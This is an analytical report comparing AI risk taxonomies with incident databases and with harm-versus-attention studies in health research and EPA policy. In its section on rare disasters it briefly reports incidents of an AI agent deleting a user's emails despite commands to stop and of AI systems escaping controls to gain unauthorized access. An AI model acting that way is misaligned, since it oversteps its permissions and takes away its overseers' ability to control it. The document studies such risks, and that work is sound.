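Incident databases cover events that caused harm or nearly did, so they offer a different check on the taxonomies than the Delphi panel's estimates of possible harm. Each incident record describes one reported event, such as a robotaxi hitting a cyclist. If taxonomists mostly list the hazards that cause the most trouble, those hazards should also account for most of the records. But the databases miss many harmful events, and they are much more likely to include some kinds of event than others.

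### How a harmful event becomes a record

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a May 2026 case in which scammers reportedly cloned a daughter's voice and defrauded her mother with a fake kidnapping call. Before a harm like this becomes an incident record, someone has to notice it, as victims of fraud often do, and trace it to AI, since a human mimic could have made the same call. A journalist or someone else then has to report it. Editors decide whether the report fits their definition of an incident, and a person or a language model then assigns it to a category.

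An unfair rejection by hiring software can drop out much earlier. The applicant gets a standard email and may not know that software made the decision, let alone that it would have accepted someone similar of another race. Some invented figures show how much this could distort a count:

| Number of events | Voice-cloning scams | Unfair rejections by hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | 1,000 | 10,000 |
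| Someone notices | 800 | 1,000 |
| Someone traces it to AI | 400 | 100 |
| Someone reports it | 40 | 10 |
| Editors accept it | 20 | 5 |

The database would contain four times as many scams as unfair rejections, even though the rejections were ten times as common.

Editing incident records also involves guesswork. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) draws on years of this work and concludes that some uncertainty is unavoidable. News reports often leave unclear what caused an incident, how far the harm spread, how severe it was and how the AI system worked.

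### The main databases

Anyone can submit a report to the public AI Incident Database. Its editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event under one incident number. Between May and July 2026 they added 148 incidents, which brought the numbering to 1618. It reached 1681 by 8 September and has since passed 1780. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. These yearly figures can change because the editors keep adding older cases, such as a February 2023 failure of Google's earthquake alerts that they added in 2026.

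The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts records from the AI Incident Database into the subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* lists the tracker's current size as 1,600 incidents. According to the AI Incident Database's 2025 description of the method, a language model summarizes each incident, identifies the harms and chooses a subdomain. In a separate step, it rates each harm's severity, using ten kinds of harm and five levels much like those in the Delphi study.

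A much larger collection, the *AIM* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), held between 17,000 and 18,000 entries in mid-September 2026. Software gathers them from the news, and the total includes "hazards", by which the OECD means events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so. Of 17 consecutive entries from 12 to 14 September, eight were hazards, such as a warning from China's minister of state security. Two of the eight seem to describe the same call by AI executives for slower development. The total is therefore a better measure of news coverage of AI than of how often AI causes harm.

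### Hazards in incidents and in taxonomies

The tracker's current page ranks the repository's seven domains but gives no percentages. Malicious actors account for the most incidents, followed by AI system safety. An earlier edition, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, covered about 1,200 incidents and attributed 35% to malicious actors and 22% to AI system safety. The AI Incident Database publishes counts for all the domains, but only for an older set of 988 incidents. The table compares these counts with the repository's April 2025 figures from Slattery and colleagues.

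| Domain | Share of taxonomies | Share of taxonomy entries | Share of 988 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 76% | 19% | at most 4% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 75% | 26% | 26% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 71% | 16% | 29% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 15% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 68% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 49% | 7% | at most 4% |
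| Misinformation | 46% | 4% | 11% |

The database lists only the five largest domains, which leaves 40 incidents (4%) for the other two. Each incident is assigned to one domain, whereas a taxonomy can cover all seven, so it is fairer to compare a domain's share of incidents with its share of taxonomy entries than with its share of documents. Socioeconomic and environmental harm has a far larger share of entries than of incidents, while misinformation and malicious use have larger shares of incidents. The rank correlation between the domains' document shares and incident counts is between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on how the 40 incidents are split between the two unlisted domains. This correlation is weak, and with only seven domains it could easily be due to chance.

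The subdomains differ more. The database gives counts for the five largest, and subtracting those counts from the domain totals gives upper limits for several others.

| Subdomain | Share of taxonomies, March 2026 | Incidents, out of 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 54% | 253 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 38% | 193 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 115 |
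| False or misleading information | 38% | 105 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 50% | 84 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | at most 8 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | at most 6 |
| Loss of consensus reality | 17% | at most 4 |

Fraud is the clearest case of a hazard that is more prominent in incidents than in taxonomies. It ties for ninth by the share of taxonomies that mention it, but it was the largest subdomain in the edition with about 1,200 incidents, accounting for 329 of them (27%). False information also has many incidents relative to its coverage (38% of taxonomies). Neither hazard is rare in taxonomies, however, because the average subdomain appears in about 35% of them.

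Among the hazards that fewer than a fifth of taxonomies mention, only unequal performance across groups seems to have many incidents (between 20 and 84 of the 988, by subtraction). Competitive dynamics and loss of consensus reality are uncommon in both the taxonomies and the incident records. The incident records therefore give little evidence that taxonomists have overlooked a whole subdomain that is already causing a lot of reported harm.

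The opposite mismatch, where a hazard is common in taxonomies but rare in incident records, is much larger. Cyberattacks and weapons appear in 60% of taxonomies but in fewer than 1% of these incidents. AI systems that pursue their own goals appear in 49% of taxonomies and also in fewer than 1% of the incidents. Inequality, concentrated power and environmental damage each appear in around 40% of taxonomies, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative found no more than three incidents in any year for the whole domain that contains them.

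The fraud result is partly due to the breadth of the category, which includes plagiarism, blackmail and sexual deepfakes as well as scams. The AI system safety domain supplies 26% of both taxonomy entries and incidents, but the two are distributed differently within the domain. Of its 261 incidents, 253 involve systems that worked badly, while the subdomain for such failures supplies only about a third of its entries.

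The timing of the two collections also matters. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) found some malicious intent in only 8 of the 92 incidents then in the database. The tracker's later edition classed 51% of incidents as intentional, a somewhat broader label, and attributed 57% of those from 2025 to malicious actors. Many of the repository's taxonomies, including Weidinger's from 2022, are older than the tools behind this change. A new set of taxonomies might give fraud a higher share and so narrow the gap, even if people wrote them no more carefully.

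### Counting incidents and weighing harm

A count gives every incident the same weight. In September 2026 these four cases were close together in the database:

| Incident number | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| 1677 | The AI company xAI powered a data center with dozens of gas turbines that had no federal air permit |
| 1678 | A self-driving car killed a nesting duck in Austin, Texas |
| 1679 | A Lyft driver used an AI-generated picture to claim $75 in damage from a passenger |
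| 1681 | A retired couple in Georgia lost about $800,000 in a cryptocurrency scam |

Each of the four incidents adds one to a count, regardless of scale. The couple lost more than 10,000 times what the driver claimed. Reuters calculated that 30 of the turbines could emit about 2,500 short tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 25 times the level at which a plant needs a permit, though the company maintains that its turbines are temporary and don't need one.

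The number of victims per incident can vary just as widely. The OECD monitor has a single entry for 12 websites containing deepfake pornography of about 1,200 people. The failure of the earthquake alerts is also one incident, although millions of people reportedly received no urgent warning.

Weighting incidents by harm would give a very different picture, which the tracker's severity ratings are meant to allow. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, and that malicious actors have caused a growing share of them. It had found only one incident that did more than negligible direct damage to the environment. Users can sort severe and catastrophic incidents by subdomain in an interactive chart, but the project has published no summary of the results.

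However, the ratings are a weak basis for a ranking. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with AI research backgrounds independently rated ten incidents on all ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final, negotiated ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This suggests the models are about as good as people at this task, but it doesn't show that either can rate severity reliably from news reports.

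Analysts shouldn't add up even accurate scores, for the same reason that the Delphi panel's average scores don't measure expected harm. They would do better to estimate the deaths or losses in each incident and add those. One very bad event would then often outweigh hundreds of small ones, and the ranking of hazards could change completely from year to year.

### Two taxonomies built from incidents

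Some researchers have built taxonomies from incidents instead of from earlier papers. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues analyzed 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). They used the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, but left out the OECD's because software selects its incidents. For each incident, two researchers recorded who suffered, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. The resulting taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure and 41 harms in 12 categories.

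Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 incidents (40%). Problems with how developers collected data contributed to 86, undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI to 80, and false statements by AI systems to 56. Only three incidents involved the resources that AI consumes, and only three involved developers being unclear about a model's abilities and limits. Both topics are much more prominent in the MIT repository, where 38% of taxonomies mention environmental harm and 31% mention lack of transparency.

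Li and colleagues also found that most incidents harmed people who weren't using the AI system, such as the subject of a deepfake. This would be hard to learn from taxonomies written from theory, which usually classify the harm but not who suffers it. A developer who only tests whether a chatbot gives its own users safe answers will miss many of these harms. But the result depends on the choice of incidents. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents, which also covered older kinds of AI, found that most harmed the person using the system.

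The second taxonomy, LILAC, comes from MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. For *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (2024), Stanley and Lettie searched the AI Incident Database for "chatbot" or "LLM" (large language model) and got 135 results. They kept the 52 in which a system's answers in conversation had led or could lead to harm, and grouped these into ten categories, such as false information, bad advice and emotional bonds with users. The MIT AI Risk Repository describes LILAC as based on 135 incidents, but that is the number of search results before this selection.

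Stanley and Lettie compared LILAC with a list of 12 generative AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They had developed LILAC without using that list, but nine of the 12 risks had a counterpart in LILAC. The other three were environmental impacts, intellectual property and problems in the supply chain of AI components. LILAC also had one category that NIST's list lacked, "performative utterances", in which a chatbot makes a commitment that its owner never intended, as when one agreed to sell a car for $1.

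The matching categories can still differ a lot in content. NIST lists information that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The LILAC counterpart is "information enabling malicious actions", and its only incident is a user who built malware. A list written from theory tends to include the worst plausible case, while one built from incidents covers what has already happened and can be more specific. For example, LILAC separates false information about a company's policy, which led Air Canada to pay a passenger damages, from false accusations against a person.

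Incident-based lists also depend on what their makers already had in mind. Li and colleagues started with harms from Weidinger's taxonomy and one other, and the incidents added only one new one, "overburdening ecosystems", in which AI-written material overwhelms a space intended for people. For example, magazines closed their submission pages because they received too many AI-generated stories. Finding only one new harm could mean that the earlier lists were nearly complete, or that people who code incidents using an existing list mostly find what is on it. The agreement between LILAC and NIST favors the first explanation, at least for chatbots.

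LILAC lacks intellectual property partly because Stanley and Lettie excluded incidents that were only about how companies obtained their training data. They also added a few items from outside the database, including addiction to chatbots and biased recommendations, because they knew of these problems but had found no suitable incident. Both taxonomies joined the MIT repository in December 2025 and are now among the 74 documents in the coverage count. The comparison between taxonomies and incidents is therefore no longer fully independent, though two documents can't change the shares much.

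### Harms that seldom become incidents

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition also requires it to be sudden. Many of the harms that taxonomists worry about happen gradually. A company that uses AI to avoid replacing people who leave could have 1,000 fewer jobs after five years without anything newsworthy happening on any one day. Li and colleagues give global warming and the loss of critical thinking as examples of harms that are measurable only over months or years.

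Such harms mostly enter the database when somebody sues or an investigator finds a broken rule. Atherton's roundup puts only 5 of its 148 incidents under economic and employment harm. One is a claim that Meta's AI-assisted layoffs disproportionately affected employees on protected leave. Similarly, the gas turbines' missing permits gave reporters a specific event to write about. Concentrated power may be even harder to record, since a company can become dominant without breaking any law.

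The low incident counts for socioeconomic harm are therefore weak evidence either that taxonomists exaggerate the harm or that it is large. Employment and wage statistics would be a better source for effects on jobs, and air measurements would be a better source for pollution.

Press attention also affects the records. The duck's death in Austin made the news because the car was driving itself and the neighbors knew the duck, although drivers kill animals every day. Li and colleagues suspect that the press overreports sensational subjects such as deepfakes. Workers and students may hide their use of AI, and companies have little reason to publicize faults they find during development. Only about 2% of incidents in the tracker arose before an AI system's release, compared with 13% of the risks in the taxonomies.

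Incident counts also depend on language and location. After reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases that had received little or no attention abroad. As a result, 14 of the 25 incidents in the roundup's group on political influence concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Still, this one suggests that the database may lack many incidents from countries whose newspapers nobody has searched. The MIT repository excludes documents that aren't in English, so the taxonomies and the incident records may miss some of the same harms.

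The databases also don't record how often people use each kind of AI system. Robotaxis with 20 recorded accidents could still be safer per mile than delivery robots with 10 if they travel 100 times as far. A rising number of recorded incidents can mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that editors have had more time to search.

### Rare disasters and the rule of three

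A record without a disaster is weak evidence about the chance of one. If a hazard has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in five years, the record will contain no catastrophe nine times out of ten. Even at the 21.5% chance the Delphi panel gave for dangerous capabilities, five years without a catastrophe would be the most likely outcome.

Statisticians use the rule of three to work out what a quiet record can rule out. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is p every year. The chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. By convention, a value of p is still compatible with the record if it would produce so many quiet years at least 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the highest compatible value is about:

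p = 3/n

A hundred years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a yearly chance of up to about 3%. Ten years are compatible with up to 30% by the same approximation, but it is less accurate for short records, and the exact figure is 26%. A 10% chance over five years is equivalent to about 2.1% a year, and ruling that out would take roughly 140 years without a catastrophe. The rule also assumes that the chance stays the same, but AI systems change so fast that the absence of a catastrophe in 2016 is almost no evidence about the chance of one in 2027.

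Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose someone thinks the five-year chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. Five years without a catastrophe are almost as probable in the first case (90%) as in the second (99%), so they lower the probability of the first case only from 50% to 48%.

A skeptic could reply that large disasters usually follow smaller ones, so if AI systems that pursue their own goals were a serious danger, there should already be minor cases. This is a fair point. An absence of minor cases would be better evidence than an absence of catastrophes, because minor cases have had many more chances to occur. If a system completed a million independent tasks without once ignoring an instruction to stop, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about three such failures per million tasks.

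Some recorded incidents do involve a loss of control over AI systems. In February 2026, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a Meta executive who works on AI alignment, despite her commands to stop. The OECD monitor has a September entry on AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped controls and gained unauthorized access to other systems. Neither incident shows that a catastrophe is likely, but they make it harder to dismiss the hazard for lack of recorded cases. Some other hazards, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, may not produce smaller incidents first.

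### The case for using incidents, and better reporting

Incident records are still the only measure here that depends on harm having occurred. A taxonomist can add a hazard because it sounds plausible or appeared in an earlier list, and an expert can rate it highly for the same reasons, but someone who submits an incident has to point to an event. The link to harm is imperfect, because the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses and unproven allegations. When a report didn't establish whether anyone had suffered harm, Li and colleagues assumed the worst, as they did for a chatbot that persuaded a user to have a dog put down.

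Incident records are much better evidence that a hazard is real than that it is rare. The 329 recorded incidents of fraud and manipulation are probably a small fraction of the true number, but they show that the hazard is more than speculative, which is a good reason for taxonomists to include it and for auditors to test for it. They aren't enough to show that fraud is neglected, because banks and police forces already work on it.

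New reporting rules should fill some of the gaps. According to TIME, the European Union's AI Act and a California law, SB 53, require developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents to the authorities. These rules could reveal failures that companies would otherwise keep private, but they will add few records of cases such as hiring software rejecting an applicant. Confidential reporting, which MITRE has been developing, may lead companies to admit more because their names would stay out of the news. Li and colleagues hope it will make the records more representative.

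Classification is also improving. In the June 2026 pilot, the MIT team tested eight language models. After the team clarified its instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classification schemes. But the pilot covered only ten incidents, so one different answer could change a score by ten percentage points. The team plans a larger study in which human experts review more incidents, and plans to reclassify the whole database.

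The pilot report also suggests that a model could score how relevant every category is to an incident instead of choosing one. An incident in which a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to commit suicide could then count toward both toxic content and overreliance. This would make incident counts more comparable with document shares, since a taxonomy can also cover several subdomains. Comparing rates of harm would also require figures from companies on how many people use each system and for what.

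## Attention and measured harm in health and environmental policy

Expert ratings and incident records are both uncertain measures of how much harm each AI hazard does, so when they disagree with the taxonomies, it is hard to tell which is wrong. In medicine, death records and health surveys give a fair estimate of the harm from each disease, and budgets and news archives show how much attention it gets. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a rougher comparison of harm and attention for pollution in 1987. These comparisons show how closely attention follows harm in those two fields, but not which AI hazards matter most.

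### Research funding and disease burden

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest public funder of medical research in the United States. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1999, Gross, Anderson and Powe compared NIH's 1996 spending on 29 conditions with six measures of the harm each condition did to Americans: deaths, years of life lost, days in hospital, new cases, existing cases, and disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which combine early death with time spent ill. According to the National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025), the study found that funding correlated strongly with DALYs but not with the other measures. Someone who counted only cases would have concluded that NIH gave little attention to harm.

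Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011) report in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* that DALYs explained 39% of the variation in 1996 funding, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.62. If funding and burden both followed bell curves, a disease in the lower half for funding would have a 71% chance of also being in the lower half for burden. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*, call the same relationship weak. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the correlation is well above zero but most of the variation remains unexplained.

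Other researchers have repeated the comparison. Gillum and colleagues used funding from 2006. Gross, Anderson and Powe returned to the question in 2021, with Ballreich, in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*. A 2022 paper, *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*, used 38 categories of disease. Carter and Gevorkian made the most recent broad comparison, which covered 27 diseases from 1994 to 2019.

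| Study | Diseases | Year of funding | Correlation with DALYs | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, Anderson and Powe | 29 | 1996 | 0.62 | 39% |
| Gillum and colleagues | 29 | 2006 | 0.57 | 33% |
| *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* | 46 | 2008 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Same study | 46 | 2019 | 0.34 | 12% |
| *Exploring static and dynamic relationships* | 38 | 2017 | 0.56 | 31% |
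| Carter and Gevorkian, without HIV/AIDS | 26 | 1996–2019 | about 0.36 | 13% on average |
| Same study, with HIV/AIDS | 27 | 1996–2019 | close to 0 | under 2% |

The last two rows differ only in whether they include HIV/AIDS, which has a small burden in the United States and very high funding. Carter and Gevorkian removed each disease in turn, and no other made nearly as much difference. As a hypothetical example, suppose five diseases have burdens of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and receive funding in exact proportion, so the correlation is 1. Adding a sixth disease with a burden of 1 and funding of 30 lowers the correlation to 0.14. Taking logarithms first, to compare ratios instead of absolute amounts, gives 0.34 for the same six diseases.

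Gillum and colleagues used a log-linear model, while Carter and Gevorkian used plain percentages, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. A rank correlation also limits the effect of outliers, because a disease with ten times the funding of any other still only ranks first.

Carter and Gevorkian found even weaker relationships for the other measures. When HIV/AIDS was excluded, existing cases explained on average 9% of the variation in funding, deaths and years of life lost 6% each, and new cases 2%. The choice of measure also matters when comparing cancers. Mohindroo and Thomas (2026) argue in *Incidence, Mortality, and Federal Research Funding by Cancer Type in the US* that counting new cases is not enough because it ignores how often a cancer kills. They found that the most lethal cancers receive disproportionately little federal money, according to AJMC's *Federal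 Cancer Research Funding Misaligned With Mortality Burden* (2026).

### Diseases with more or less money than their burden predicts

Gillum and colleagues estimated that in 2006 AIDS received about $2.5 billion more funding than its DALYs predicted, and diabetes $390 million more. Depression received $719 million less than predicted, injuries $691 million less and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease $613 million less.

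These gaps don't show that NIH made mistakes, because a disease can look overfunded when earlier funding has reduced the harm it causes. Drugs from earlier research are a large part of why HIV now does so little damage in the United States. HIV research also helped scientists develop treatments for hepatitis C.

The comparisons also need a standard for how much funding each disease should receive. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a "fair-share principle", under which each disease would get research money in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving tractability aside. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research*, objects that tractability and cost can't be left aside, and that totals don't show how badly each person suffers. In 2019, back and neck pain caused 3.4% of the world's DALYs, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%.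 The principle would give the two pairs almost equal funding if they were equally tractable, although a typical person with malaria loses far more health than one with a sore back.

The National Academies use a stricter test for underinvestment in treatments. A disease must have a high burden, existing treatments must leave much of that burden in place, and current investment must be too low to address what remains. Low spending is only one of the three conditions, so a funding table alone can't show underinvestment.

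Past funding predicts present funding much better than disease burden does. Across the 46 diseases that Ballreich and three colleagues examined, funding in 2019 had a correlation of 0.88 with funding in 2008. Carter and Gevorkian suggest that this is because established laboratories keep winning grants, reviewers favor well-known authors, and officials may have lasting preferences.

Alzheimer's disease and other dementias are an exception. NIH funding for them rose from $530 million in 2008 to about $2.4 billion in 2019, mostly because Congress decided to spend more, while their share of the disease burden hardly changed. Some researchers responded by mentioning Alzheimer's in grants that had little to do with it, so even a funding total can partly reflect fashionable wording.

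### Research papers and the global burden

Counts of research papers resemble counts of taxonomies more than budgets do, because papers and taxonomies both show what people write about. In *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public funding withdrawal* (2025), Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues used language models to link 8.6 million papers to two decades of data on the global burden of disease. The gap between research and disease burden has halved since 1999, according to the University of Mannheim's *Medical Research Often Fails to Meet Actual Needs* (2025).

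Most of the improvement came from a decline in infectious diseases in some regions, which brought the disease burden closer to what researchers were already studying, rather than from researchers responding to need. Georgia Tech's *Study Reveals Risk of Widening Divide in Global Health Research* (2025) calls the improvement "mostly accidental". Schmallenbach and colleagues expect the gap to widen again unless funders deliberately follow changes in disease. A better match between attention and harm at one date is therefore weak evidence that attention responds to harm.

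### News coverage and causes of death

News coverage tracks harm much less closely than research funding does. In a 1979 comparison of newspaper reports with causes of death, quoted in *Charting Death*, Combs and Slovic found that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide, but newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease. Each homicide death therefore got roughly 3,000 times as many articles as each death from disease. Homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long, so the gap is even larger when measured by space.

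Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) made a similar comparison for the United States in 2023. It covered the 12 leading causes of death plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. Together, these 15 causes accounted for 76% of all deaths. The researchers counted articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and on the Fox News website that mentioned each cause. The table shows three of these causes, with shares calculated across all 15. The terrorism figures are estimates based on the 16 terrorism deaths that year and the researchers' ratio of coverage to deaths.

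| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of *New York Times* coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 3% |
| Cancer | 27% | 4% |
| Terrorism | 0.0007% | about 12% |

Homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage in the three outlets. The outlets differ widely in their politics, but their coverage was similar. Fox News mentioned homicide somewhat more often, and the *New York Times* mentioned terrorism more often. Their coverage was similar because they all favor new and dramatic events, which readers want to hear about, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the coverage reflected the danger.

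Newspapers have a good reason not to cover causes of death in proportion to their death tolls. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same every day. Our World in Data does not think coverage should match deaths exactly, and admits that its own articles don't. The mismatch is a problem mainly for readers who judge how dangerous something is by how much coverage it gets.

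In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people to judge how often various causes kill. Participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, and they also exaggerated some specific causes compared with others that were equally frequent. The researchers traced the errors to several possible sources, including how often people hear about an event and how easily they can remember or imagine it. Warning people about these errors didn't help them correct their answers. Taxonomists who write a list from memory may have the same difficulty, and checking the list against AI incident records would only partly help, since those records also depend on press coverage.

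### The EPA's ranking of environmental problems

In February 1987 the EPA published *Unfinished Business*, a comparison of 31 environmental problems, from pesticide residues to global warming. About 75 of the agency's managers and experts had spent around nine months ranking them. Morgenstern (1987), who directed the office responsible, described the work in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*.

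The staff ranked the problems separately for cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as damaged materials and poor visibility. No problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four. The staff judged the risk that remained under existing controls and did not consider how easily anyone could reduce it. The table compares some of their findings with the agency's effort and with public concern as measured in national polls.

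| Problem | Risk, according to staff | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution, including radon | High for health | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

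Morgenstern concluded that the EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to its staff's estimates of risk. This is partly because Congress writes the laws the EPA carries out, and members of Congress respond to voters. In 1990 the agency's Science Advisory Board, a group of outside experts, reviewed the study and reached much the same conclusion, according to GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors. The auditors cautioned that the polls and the staff rankings aren't directly comparable because they came from different questions.

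The gap between effort and risk didn't prove that the agency had its priorities wrong. Industrial water pollution posed a relatively low risk partly because the agency had worked hard to control it, and the risk might rise again if the work stopped. Morgenstern thought past control efforts explained much less about hazardous waste, where the risk appeared low even without a long history of large programs.

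Morgenstern did suspect that money should move toward high-risk problems that got little effort. He expected diminishing returns on spending, and thought research, public education and new legislation would probably be good value for almost any serious hazard. This argument at least starts from an estimate of risk and takes some account of tractability, but he acknowledged that his team had not done the analysis to support it.

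### How much of the ranking was measurement?

The EPA's estimates were much less reliable than death statistics. The staff had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but hundreds or even thousands of other chemicals might belong in the same category. The 30 could have been a small part of the danger, or they could have been the worst pollutants if the agency had chosen to study those first. The staff filled such gaps with their own judgment. *Unfinished Business* therefore compared priorities with expert opinions similar to the Delphi ratings of AI hazards.

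The 31 problems mostly followed the boundaries of existing laws and programs, and some overlapped. If chemicals from a waste site leaked into drinking water, the staff had to decide whether to count this as a waste problem, a water problem or both.

Critics of such rankings, including the philosopher Mark Sagoff, have argued that environmental policy is unavoidably about values, which a technical ranking can hide. Morgenstern asked whether people care more about a small risk of birth defects in future generations or a higher rate of stomach illness now. The auditors also asked whether a risk to infants is worse than one to old people. More data on case numbers would not answer either question.

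When someone combines the health and environmental lists, the ranking can depend on how much weight each list gets. Suppose a high risk scores 3 and a low risk scores 1. Chemicals in consumer products then score 3 for health and 1 for the environment, and global warming scores the reverse. With equal weights, both average 2. Giving health 60% of the weight puts consumer products ahead by 2.2 to 1.8, and giving the environment 60% reverses the order. A reader who saw only the final ranking might take it for a scientific finding about which problem is worse.

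The EPA avoided this mistake by keeping its four lists separate. But its staff left out whether people had chosen a risk, how familiar it was and whether it fell on them fairly. A family may reasonably object more to a company's waste dump next door than to natural radon in its basement, even if the radon is more likely to kill them. Some of the gap between the public and the experts could therefore have come from different values rather than ignorance. Values can't easily explain the whole gap, because many people in the 1980s had probably never heard that radon was dangerous.

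### Applying these comparisons to AI taxonomies

Three news outlets can agree closely and all be a poor guide to danger, so agreement among 72 taxonomies isn't enough to show that they track harm. Old priorities can also persist in taxonomies after the facts change. A hazard may also do little harm because people have paid attention to it. For example, companies' precautions could partly explain why few AI incidents involve weapons.

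The size of these correlations can't be applied to AI risk taxonomies. Money that a funding agency spends on diabetes can't go to depression, and newspapers have to compete for readers' time, but a taxonomist can add a hazard by writing one more line. Taxonomies could track harm less closely than NIH funding does because adding a hazard takes so little effort, or more closely than newspaper coverage does because their authors are specialists who don't need a new story every day.

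Document shares also contain less information than budgets do. If researchers had noted only whether NIH spent anything on each of the 29 conditions in 2006, nearly every condition would have received the same mark, hiding the $2.5 billion surplus for AIDS and the $719 million shortfall for depression. A fair comparison with the taxonomies would require counting how many separate funders supported work on each disease, and nobody appears to have checked how closely such a count tracks DALYs.

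The most serious difference is in how people measure harm. Health researchers regularly update DALY estimates for hundreds of conditions, though the measure has many critics, and NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) lists burden data next to spending on each disease. AI hazards have no comparable table, and there is no agreed unit for adding up harms as different as a stolen pension and a biased hiring decision.

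Even with a good unit, researchers would still have to decide how to divide the harm among causes. Wang points out that global burden estimates assign lost health to diseases and largely leave out the social conditions behind them, which favors laboratory research over public health. A table of AI harms could likewise assign every death to cyberattacks and leave out the competitive dynamics behind them.
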